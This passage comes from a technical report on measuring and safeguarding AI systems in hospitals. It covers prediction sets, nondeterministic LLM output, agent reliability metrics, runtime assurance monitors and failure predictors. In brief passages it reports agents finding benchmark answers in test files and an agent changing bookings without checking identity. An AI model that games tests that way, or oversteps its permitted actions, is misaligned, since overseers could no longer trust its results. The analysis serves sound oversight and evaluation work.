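Coverage concerns the program's output, but a person makes the final decision. In a randomised trial with preregistered main comparisons, Cresswell and colleagues tested whether prediction sets help people. Each of nine groups of 50 people did one of three tasks: naming an object in a picture shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name referred to. For each task, one group had no help, one saw the model's three best answers, and one saw a conformal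 set. The two kinds of set had about the same coverage, and the researchers told participants what it was.

| Task | Accuracy of the model's top answer | Average size of conformal set | Effect compared with no help | Effect compared with three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The effects are differences in average accuracy, divided by the typical spread between people. All six are statistically significant. For emotions, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

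Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. Because no group in the trial saw only the model's best answer, it is unclear whether people benefited from the information about uncertainty or simply from seeing that answer. Cresswell and colleagues describe an earlier study by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller that did compare single answers with sets, but they object that it used hand-picked images, which breaks exchangeability.

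On emotions and names, the model alone was also more accurate than people with any kind of help. On objects, people with sets were more accurate than the model overall, but they tended to do worse than people without help on classes the model often got wrong, such as batteries and buckets.

People in this trial could ignore the set, but Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested what happens when they can't. Their 2,751 participants made 194,407 predictions about distorted pictures of everyday things in 16 categories. Some had to choose from the set, while others could also pick "Other" and answer from outside it. Working alone, people were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier.

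At every useful value of α, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could answer outside it. The people who could answer outside the set sometimes found the right answer when the set lacked it, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one.

This result doesn't justify forcing a doctor to choose from a set. When the right answer is missing, a forced choice is always wrong, so a set with 95% coverage guarantees errors in about 5% of cases, however skilled the person is. Participants had much room to improve because they were wrong 24% of the time on their own, but a pharmacist who is wrong once in 100 cases would do worse with the set. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, as in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues.

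Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) address this danger in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. They count a case as harmful if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system, and they use conformal risk control to keep the share of such cases below a limit the designer chooses. In data from two studies with people, they found a trade-off between less harm and higher accuracy.

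*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the method to several experts, since important decisions often involve more than one. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) notes that earlier studies gave the person one prediction set and let them make the final decision, and it considers collaboration over several rounds instead.

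Hullman and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a set does not show how likely each of its members is. A doctor who sees "melanoma or psoriasis" doesn't know whether melanoma has a chance of 50% or 2%. If missing a melanoma loses valuable time, the doctor may be right to test for it even when psoriasis is more likely. The doctor could weigh that risk with well-calibrated probabilities, where diagnoses given a 30% chance prove correct about 30% of the time. With only the set, the doctor can take a simpler approach and rule out the most dangerous diagnosis in it before acting on any other.

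## Measuring language models and agents that vary from run to run

The weight program always gives the same estimate for the same picture, so one run per picture is enough to test it. A language model that drafts letters for patients leaving hospital may write a different letter each time it receives the same record. An agent, a language model that can also take actions such as searching records or booking appointments, may take different actions each time. The hospital therefore has to judge a range of possible outputs for every case, and none of them is a number it can compare with a reading from the scales.

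### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Most systems then sample, meaning they pick a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens. At temperature zero, the system always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

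Even when a language model always picks the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different outputs, because rounding makes a computer's totals depend slightly on the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* describes 1,000 outputs from one prompt that first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 continued one way and eight another.

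Horace He argues in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a language model's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. The article appeared on 10 September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, and Willison (2025) quotes its main argument. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with demand. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the answer. Engineers used to blame the variation on the thousands of calculations that a graphics processor runs at once, which may finish in any order. However, a typical run of a language model usually contains no additions whose order depends on which calculation finishes first.

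*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) separates batch-dependent variation from true run-to-run variation, which occurs even when the input and the batch stay the same. *DiFR* (2025) describes another cause of variation in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to some of many specialised parts. Those parts have limited capacity, so other users' tokens can affect which parts handle a given token.

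A supplier who tests the letter writer overnight on a quiet server may get different letters from those nurses will see at noon, so the test should run under normal load.

### Making the outputs identical

He's remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the processor, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, built on these batch-invariant kernels. In 50 trials of one prompt, SGLang's normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while its deterministic mode produced one. The developers also made sampling repeatable, so that the same prompt and seed, a user-supplied number that fixes the random choices, give the same text even above temperature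 zero.

Deterministic mode is slower. LMSYS reports a slowdown of 61.5% for He's original version and 34.35% on average for its own, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) objects that the mode slows every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication could have an overhead of up to 36.2 times. *CoRun* keeps most of the standard kernels and controls how the server groups requests, because most of these kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch's shape stays the same.

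*DiFR* points out that batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only while the model, software and processor type stay the same. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the kernels alone are not enough, because the server's scheduler and its store of earlier calculations determine what the kernels receive. A supplier who promises repeatable outputs should therefore test the whole server and repeat the test after any hardware change.

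A model can produce the same output every time and still be wrong. Suppose a model, run many times on one patient's record, writes the correct dose in seven letters out of ten. With deterministic inference, it writes the same letter on every run, but that letter may have the wrong dose. Across many such patients, about 30% will still get a letter with the wrong dose. Nurses also lose a warning sign, because repeated runs no longer give different doses when the model is uncertain.

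Repeatable outputs are still useful after an incident, when engineers need to reproduce the error and check that they have corrected it.

### Setting a limit for text and actions

A tolerance limit for the letter writer and an agent that books follow-up appointments might read:

> For adults leaving a general ward, no more than one letter in 1,000 may omit or misstate an allergy, a current drug or its dose. The agent may take an action outside its approved list in no more than one case in 10,000. The supplier must show with 95% confidence that the system meets both limits, using different cases, each run once under normal server load.

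Checking a letter for each required fact gives a yes-or-no answer, so two letters with different wording can both pass. But a letter could contain every required fact and also an invented diagnosis. The hospital therefore also needs to check that the patient's record supports each statement in the letter.

The limit requires different cases because five runs on the same 600 patients are not 3,000 independent tests, just as 30 pictures of one patient are not 30 patients. Repeated runs show whether the system fails on the same cases each time.

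A test can grade an agent on its final result. τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer service tasks, compares the database the agent leaves with the correct one, so it accepts any route to the right result. But an agent can take a dangerous step and still reach the correct result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that changes the right booking without checking the caller's identity. Nobody is harmed if the caller is honest, but someone who guessed a booking number could change another person's booking in the same way. This is why the hospital's limit includes a list of approved actions, which testers compare with the log of everything the agent did.

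Some violations are worse than others, so a team may also want a severity scale. Rabanser and colleagues give low, medium and high severity the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1, then calculate

$$\text{safety} = 1 - \Pr(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

This score can look reassuring even when an agent far exceeds the hospital's limit. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's results page, lists one agent with a safety score of 1.00 that broke a rule in about 1% of tasks. The score rounded up to 1.00 because the violations were mostly mild. If the limit were one case in 10,000, that agent's violation rate would be about 100 times the limit.

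The choice of severity categories also matters. The study used GPT-4o to score severity from 0 to 10. The model's instructions described scores from 6 to 8 as high and gave the exposure of personal data as an example, but the researchers counted those scores as medium, with half the maximum weight. A hospital might well disagree with that classification, and it should set its own scale before the test, with a separate limit for the most severe category.

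### Errors made by the grader

Nobody can read 30,000 letters closely, so suppliers often use another language model as the grader. Let $f$ be the true failure rate, $m$ the share of failures that the grader misses, and $a$ the share of good outputs that it wrongly fails. The failure rate it reports is

$$q = f(1-m) + (1-f)\,a$$

Suppose one letter in 1,000 is faulty, and the grader misses 20% of faulty letters and wrongly fails 1% of good ones. The measured failure rate is then 1.08%, almost eleven times the true rate. If pharmacists recheck every letter the grader failed and clear the good ones, the measured rate drops to 0.08%, which is a fifth too low. If the hospital knows $m$, the share of faulty letters the grader misses, it can correct the rate by dividing it by $1-m$. To measure $m$, the hospital can test the grader on letters with known errors of the kinds the model actually makes.

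Benchmarks for comparing agents have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When they kept only the other 26, the agents' accuracy rose and their stated confidence matched their results better, because an agent that is right but marked wrong looks overconfident. On GAIA, a collection of research tasks, an agent's score could be too high. According to the tracker, agents could find the correct answers in a file on the test computer or on public websites until the researchers closed these gaps.

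### Two agents that succeed 70% of the time

Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of runs. The steady agent always solves the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of solving any task on any run. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish them with outcome consistency. For $T$ tasks, where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent solves task $t$:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2$$

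A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The steady agent therefore scores 1. The erratic agent, which solves each task 70% of the time, scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16 over many runs.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 70% | 70% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |
| Tasks solved at least once in eight runs | 70% | 99.99% |
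| Tasks solved in all eight runs | 70% | 5.8% |

Researchers call the measures in the last two rows pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of runs. A supplier who reports pass@8 makes the erratic agent look almost perfect, although it has only a 5.8% chance of handling the same request correctly eight times in a row. An agent needs a success rate of 98.7% per run to have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, and about 99.99% per run to have a 99.9% chance.

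The steady agent is easier to use safely if its failures have something visible in common, as car A's did. Otherwise staff can only learn them one at a time. Deterministic inference would give the erratic agent a consistency score of 1 on a fixed set of prompts, but it would not help the agent solve more tasks or help anyone foresee its failures.

The erratic agent is better when someone can easily check its work and a failed attempt does no harm, because it will usually succeed within a few tries. Taking a majority vote also helps the erratic agent, but not the steady one, which would repeat its wrong answers on every run. With nine independent runs per question, the erratic agent's most common answer would be right at least 90% of the time.

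A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. In a test with five runs per task, the erratic agent sometimes succeeds or fails five times by luck, so its expected score is 0.33 instead of 0.16. In general, if $C$ is the score over many independent runs, the expected score over $K$ runs is

$$C + \frac{1-C}{K}$$

The Princeton researchers chose their formula to describe the runs they observed. A buyer interested in future runs should reverse the calculation, which turns an observed 0.71 over five runs into about 0.64.

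### The Princeton study

In work presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of the 26 airline tasks without known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but users can't set it for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

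The study's twelve metrics fall into four groups.

| Group | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, used the same kinds of action, took them in the same order and used similar time and money |
| Robustness | Accuracy after faults, changes of data format or rephrased instructions, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matched its success rate, whether it was higher for successes than for failures, and the Brier score |
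| Safety | How many tasks involved no broken rule, and how severe the violations were |

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. The researchers left safety out because an average could hide rare disasters.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On the tracker, which averages the two benchmarks, agents' outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. A high score doesn't imply a good agent, since the least accurate one succeeded in 16.7% of runs and still scored 0.80, largely because it failed many tasks every time. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives accuracies of 62.8% and 79.5% on the two benchmarks, and the tracker gives its outcome consistency as 0.71.

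Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The order could matter in a hospital even when the result is the same, since an agent should check for allergies before it drafts a prescription. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more.

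To test the effect of rephrasing, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways that people might type, with abbreviations, small errors and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers think a slight misreading matters little on τ-bench because it allows so few valid actions, while on GAIA it can lead an agent to run a different web search. The metric may understate the problem because it compares average accuracies. An agent that solved 70 tasks with the original wording and a different 70 with the new wording would get a perfect score on this metric.

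Agents coped well with technical faults, but the test was mild. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls to outside tools. In their published procedure, the test program then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent would face a lasting fault in only about 2% of calls.

### Knowing when it has failed

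The study measured predictability by asking each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration, the match between this confidence and the success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models.

Calibration alone doesn't tell a nurse which results to check. If the erratic agent gave 70% confidence to every task, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't distinguish successes from failures. The study therefore also measured discrimination, which is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent had given the success higher confidence. Random confidence would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

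On the tracker, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, which succeeded in 80.0% of runs, scored 0.54. If a hospital used this agent and had staff check its lowest-confidence results, they would find its failures only slightly faster than by checking at random. Discrimination generally improved in recent models on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and sometimes got worse.

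A confidence score given after the task can help a nurse decide whether to check a draft letter, but it comes too late if the agent has already wrongly cancelled an appointment. To decide which tasks to hand over, the hospital needs a prediction of whether the agent will succeed before it starts.

### Whether better models make these measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used only two benchmarks and one set of supporting software for each, and other software could give different results. They used a language model to judge safety, and its judgments add errors. Their choice of metrics and weights is partly subjective. They also set the temperature to zero, which removes one source of variation, so agents that need a higher temperature for their best accuracy may be less consistent than the study suggests.

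They also argue that capable models still need a separate test of reliability, because current models are far from perfect accuracy and two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a model that is always right would not need the test, since it would also always be consistent.

The objection is partly right, and the consistency formula shows how far. For an average success rate $a$, outcome consistency can't be lower than

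$$(2a-1)^2$$

The minimum consistency score rises with accuracy, from 0.16 at 70% success to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. But an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task still fails about once in 100 runs, with no learnable pattern, and the hospital's limit on unapproved actions is a hundred times stricter than that. At that level the consistency score is of little use to a buyer, who should look instead at the failures and how severe they are.

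Newer models still have a gap between accuracy and reliability. The researchers added models released from February to May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that accuracy had jumped but reliability had risen much less. On GAIA, those two models were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers' tracker doesn't include Claude Opus 4.8, so we can't tell from it whether that model has done better.

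An older worry is that models fail on tasks people assume are safe. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found that the models of the time did better on tasks that people found easier. But even among easy tasks, it found no level of difficulty at which either the models made no errors or people could be trusted to spot them. Newer models also left fewer questions unanswered than early ones and gave plausible wrong answers more often.

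The Princeton results suggest that this problem has shrunk but not disappeared. Accuracy still falls as GAIA's tasks get harder, so difficulty still helps predict where errors will occur. But GPT-5.5 scored below 80% on both benchmarks, even though GAIA's tasks are conceptually simple for people, who typically get over 90% of them right. A nurse who assumes that an agent can handle whatever she finds easy would still be wrong fairly often.

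### Longer tasks and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether errors become more random as tasks get longer. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error of a model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 when a model always gives the same wrong answer, because all of the error is bias, and 1 when the errors have no consistent direction.

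Error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance, can rise even as a model makes fewer errors. Suppose an old model has a total error of 0.20, of which 0.05 is variance, and a new one has a total error of 0.06, of which 0.04 is variance. The new model has less variance and less error of other kinds, but its error-incoherence is 67%, up from 25% in the old model. Its remaining errors are harder to predict from its earlier ones.

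The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared runs of the same question. Variance still made up a much larger share of the error in runs with more reasoning or actions than the median, although accuracy was similar. The difficulty of the question therefore can't be the whole explanation, but length may be a symptom as well as a cause, since a model that has lost track of the task may take more steps.

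Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors overall. All these models are older than the latest ones in the Princeton study. Hägele and colleagues did not test why incoherence grows, and their method needs a known correct answer, so it is less informative about open-ended work.

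The finding gives hospitals a reason to test an agent on tasks as long as the real ones. An agent that books single appointments consistently may not arrange a whole discharge consistently. Splitting the discharge into short stages, each with its own check, would give errors less chance to build up.

Averaging several attempts also reduces random errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in one science test and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. They note that this is impractical for many real-world actions, because nobody can undo a step and retry it. An agent can still draft a plan several times before it acts, and a nurse can check any step where the drafts differ.

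## Keeping outputs inside the limit during use

A dose program that has passed its tests can still fail on a new patient. The patient may fall outside the operating domain, the record may contain a typing error, or the case may be one of the few that the program gets wrong. Software around the program can catch some of these problems before anyone acts on the output.

### The order of checks

For the dose program, the checks could run in this order:

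1. Check the input. The patient must be an adult on a ward in the operating domain, with a recorded weight and a kidney test from the past day.
2. Check the output against fixed limits, such as the drug's maximum dose and the patient's recorded allergies.
3. Estimate the chance of error, for example from a conformal margin or from a separate program that predicts failures.
4. Accept the dose, correct it, defer the case to a pharmacist or fall back to the standard dose in the pharmacy's table.

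The estimate in step 3 comes from past cases, so it is unreliable for a patient unlike any of them. Step 1 therefore has to screen out such patients.

A range check alone misses many bad inputs. If someone records a 60 kg patient as weighing 80 kg, the figure is still plausible, so only a comparison with last week's weight would reveal the mistake. The international standards organisation ASTM requires both kinds of check in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). For example, a compass reading must lie between 0 and 360 degrees and be consistent with other measurements.

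Even a capable language model may not reject impossible inputs by itself. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested this with engineering problems about beams, 20 of which contained a flaw. Claude Opus 5 rejected none of the 20 at first, and only five after the researchers clarified the text. For 13 of the other 15, it wrote that the problem was infeasible but accepted it anyway. With the best wording of the rule for declining, it rejected 14 flawed problems and no valid ones. A hospital should therefore put its input checks in ordinary software and treat a model's own refusals as an extra safeguard.

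### Handing control to a simpler system

Checking single outputs is not enough for a system that acts over time, such as a drug pump or an aircraft. Software has to step in while a safe way out still exists. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the crash.

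Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex design. A complex controller, which may contain a neural network, normally runs the system, while a simpler, verified controller stands by. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the two regions that the design needs. The safe region contains every state without an accident. The recovery region is a smaller part of it, from which the simple controller can always regain control without the system leaving the safe region. The complex controller may act only while the system is in the recovery region.

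The ASTM standard turns this into a set of parts for unmanned aircraft:

1. An input manager checks the incoming data.
2. The complex function, such as an AI autopilot, proposes an action.
3. A safety monitor compares the behaviour of the function or the aircraft with a trigger threshold. This threshold lies inside the outer limits, which the standard calls predefined bounds.
4. If the behaviour crosses the threshold, a switch hands control to a recovery function.
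5. The monitor may return control once the complex function's behaviour is acceptable again.

If the aircraft crosses the outer limits, the whole arrangement has failed. The standard also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

The arrangement protects the system only where the monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it. With $D_M$ as the conditions that the monitors cover and $D_{RF}$ as those that the recovery functions cover, the protected conditions are

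$$D_{RTA} = D_{RF} \cap D_{M}$$

Suppose a drug pump's monitor detects falling blood pressure in every patient, and its recovery function then switches the pump to a fixed, slow flow. If that flow is unsafe for patients who are bleeding heavily, detecting the fall does not protect them. The hospital would have to exclude these patients from the operating domain or add a second recovery function.

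The backup has to keep the system safe, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that it does not have to perform as well as the AI. It may not need to be proven safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks during operation. In their simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft using neural networks avoided every collision even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

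### Setting the switching point

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot travels at up to 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. With $v$ as the speed, $a$ as the braking, $t$ as the delay before the brakes act and $m$ as a margin for errors in measuring distance, the robot must start to brake when an obstacle is no closer than

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + vt + m$$

At full speed, braking takes 1 metre. A delay of 0.3 seconds adds 0.6 metres, and a margin of 0.2 metres brings the total to 1.8 metres. A designer who forgot the delay would set the switch at 1.2 metres, and the robot would hit the obstacle.

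Engineers often can't write an aircraft's recovery region as a formula. Instead, the software can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre during flight and check whether it would still keep the aircraft inside its limits. If the manoeuvre is a level turn at speed $V$ and bank angle $\phi$, its radius is $V^2/(g\tan\phi)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, that is about 2.4 km. An aircraft heading straight for a forbidden area must therefore begin the turn at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the bank. Simulating the manoeuvre handles changing conditions well, but errors in the model matter more as the simulated path gets longer.

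Switching much earlier would be more cautious, but unnecessary switches interrupt the work. Engineers studied this timing for the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over when a crash is imminent. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

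The designer must also decide when the AI gets control back. If the delivery robot braked at 1.8 metres and its AI resumed control at 1.81, the two controllers could alternate several times a second. Returning control only once the path is clear for 3 metres would prevent this.

### A flight test on a modified F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version of runtime assurance with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Their software, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the backup command instead of switching abruptly:

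$$\text{command} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{pilot} + \lambda\,\text{backup}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $h$ is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if the backup manoeuvre began now, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the software intervenes. Suppose $h$ is in feet and $\beta$ is 0.01. With a margin of 500 feet, the backup supplies less than 1% of the command. At 100 feet it supplies 37%, and at zero it has full control.

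The aircraft was the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. It flew 14 test scenarios in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, with a human pilot trying to break the limits. In one scenario, the pilot started just under 21,000 feet and tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet, then to descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between the two.

Another scenario limited the load on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g, where 1 g is normal gravity. The pilot requested far more by pulling hard on the stick. The software never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. According to the researchers' simplified model of the aircraft, capping the command should have been enough. They still report a 100% success rate, but this would have counted as a failure if 4 g had been an outer limit under the ASTM standard. Capping the command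 lower, at 3.5 g for instance, would have left room for the overshoot.

The tests are good evidence that the method works on a real aircraft, but not that it rarely fails. Even if the 14 scenarios had been a random sample of flights and none had failed, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 19%, with 95% confidence. The method makes no assumption about who gives the commands, so it should also work with an AI pilot, but these flights did not include one.

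### Predicting failures before they happen

Runtime assurance needs a definition of danger that software can check. A cap on the dose can stop a tenfold overdose but not a dose 15% too high for a particular patient. For such errors, the hospital can use a second program to predict whether the first will succeed, and defer the cases that look doubtful. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes predictors that run before the system from those that also use its output. Prediction is easier with the output but, like an agent's stated confidence, can come too late.

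Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, built an early predictor of the first kind for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. GPT-3's task was to reformat data such as dates, names and phone numbers. The predictor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100. They trained it on about 194,000 records of successes and failures by GPT-3 and Google models. It used simple features, such as the model's size and whether the text contained digits or an @ sign, and did not use the model's answer.

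Given one success and one failure, the predictor assigned the success a higher chance of being correct about 92% of the time. GPT-3's own confidence was higher for the success 93% of the time, but it was available only after the model had run.

The researchers then rejected every case with a predicted chance of success below 1%. This removed 5,114 failures, or 46% of all failures, and 226 correct answers, which the paper puts at about 1.5% of all correct answers. That serves the aim of saving computing costs, but it is much too weak for a hospital, because by the paper's figures 31% of the outputs that passed were still wrong. The predictor was also too confident that the rejected cases would fail. If each had less than a 1% chance of success, at most about 53 should have succeeded, not 226.

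*100 instances is all you need* (2024) made it easier to predict how a new language model will perform, by testing it on only a small set of reference cases. On cases like those the predictor was trained on, this worked about as well as a predictor built specially for the new model, but it did worse on other kinds of cases. In the Princeton study, a model's own confidence separated its successes from its failures only weakly, so it can't easily replace a predictor.

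Errors that look like successes are the main danger. A predictor that relies on the same outdated patient weight as the dose program will miss the same errors, so it is more useful if it draws on information the program doesn't use, such as doses the patient has tolerated before.

### What deferral gains and costs

Suppose a program handles 1,000 cases and makes 100 errors. A predictor defers 150 cases, which include 70 of the errors, and people get 90% of the deferred cases right.

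| | Cases | Errors | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| Cases where the AI's output is accepted | 850 | 30 | 96.5% |
| Deferred cases, if the AI had answered | 150 | 70 | 53.3% |
| Deferred cases, answered by people | 150 | 15 | 90% |
| AI and people together | 1,000 | 45 | 95.5% |

The gain takes extra work, because people also have to handle 80 cases that the AI had right. The whole improvement comes from the predictor, since if the hospital had deferred 150 cases at random, the team would have been right 90% of the time, no better than the AI alone.

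The 96.5% that the supplier might advertise covers only the cases that the predictor classed as easy. The hospital should also ask for the team's overall accuracy, and should measure people's accuracy on deferred cases instead of ordinary ones. If people also find the deferred cases hard and get only 70% of them right, the team's accuracy falls to 92.5%. If they get less than 53.3% right, deferral lowers overall accuracy.

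Now suppose the supplier improves the AI until it makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. If the predictor still catches 70% of errors and flags the same share of correct outputs, it defers about 95 cases to people, and only seven of those are errors. If people get 90% of the deferred cases right, the team's accuracy is about 98.8%, compared with 99% for the AI alone. A deferral rule that improved accuracy with the old AI would lower it with the new one.

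The threshold for deferral should depend on how serious an error would be, as in the rule Bansal and colleagues use for accepting an AI's answer. If a hospital would do up to 200 checks to prevent one wrong dose, and a pharmacist is wrong 2% of the time, it should defer a case to the pharmacist when the AI's chance of error is above 2% + 1/200 = 2.5%. But deferral alone rarely meets a very strict limit. A program that exceeds its error limit once in 1,000 doses would need a predictor that catches over 90% of those errors to get down to one in 10,000.

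### When most alarms are false

As an AI improves, a larger share of the alarms about it will be false. If $f$ is the AI's error rate, $s$ the share of errors that the monitor catches and $a$ the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{fs}{fs + (1-f)\,a}$$

A monitor might catch 90% of an AI's errors and wrongly flag 5% of its correct outputs. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, two in three alarms are real, but if it errs in one case in 1,000, only about one in 56 is. A pharmacist who has dismissed 55 false alarms may well dismiss the next alarm even if it is real.

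*Beyond Compilation* (2026) found this effect with current models. Its researchers used the language model GPT-5.2 to judge whether AI systems had correctly translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. GPT-5.2 rejected 64 translations by the researchers' own agent, and 53 of them had real errors. It also rejected 29 translations by Claude Opus 5.5, of which three had real errors, and 25 by GPT-6 Astra, of which one did. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected at least 11% of the newer models' translations, compared with an estimated 8% of the agent's.

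Adding a second judge helped more than asking the first one again. Requiring Claude Sonnet 5 to reject a translation as well removed 20 of 49 false alarms and still caught all four real errors. Asking GPT-5.2 five more times and following the majority removed 13 of 50 false alarms but missed two of the four errors. Four errors are too few to give reliable rates, but a hospital that wants fewer false alarms should still try adding a different kind of check first.

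False alarms can also leave people without protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single unnecessary recovery manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Pilots can switch the system off or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, and having the off switch increased their trust.

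How much evidence a monitor should need before it acts depends on how much harm a false alarm does. An unnecessary manoeuvre can ruin a fighter pilot's mission, but when a lift door reopens for no reason, people only lose a few seconds. A hospital can let a drug pump's monitor slow the flow on weak evidence if the slower flow is harmless, and require stronger evidence before the monitor stops the drug.

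### Noticing drift when correct answers arrive late

A monitor that works at launch may stop working as conditions change. The surest sign of drift is a rising error rate, but the hospital can't measure it without correct answers, which often come late. Suppose the program recommends 1,200 doses a day, a random audit covers 5% of them, and a panel of pharmacists takes two weeks to agree on the correct dose for each audited case. Then a change in conditions raises the error rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

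Let $r$ be the new error rate, $v$ the number of doses a day, $k$ the audited share and $d$ the delay in days. The average number of errors before the hospital learns of the first one is

$$\frac{1}{k} + r\,v\,d$$

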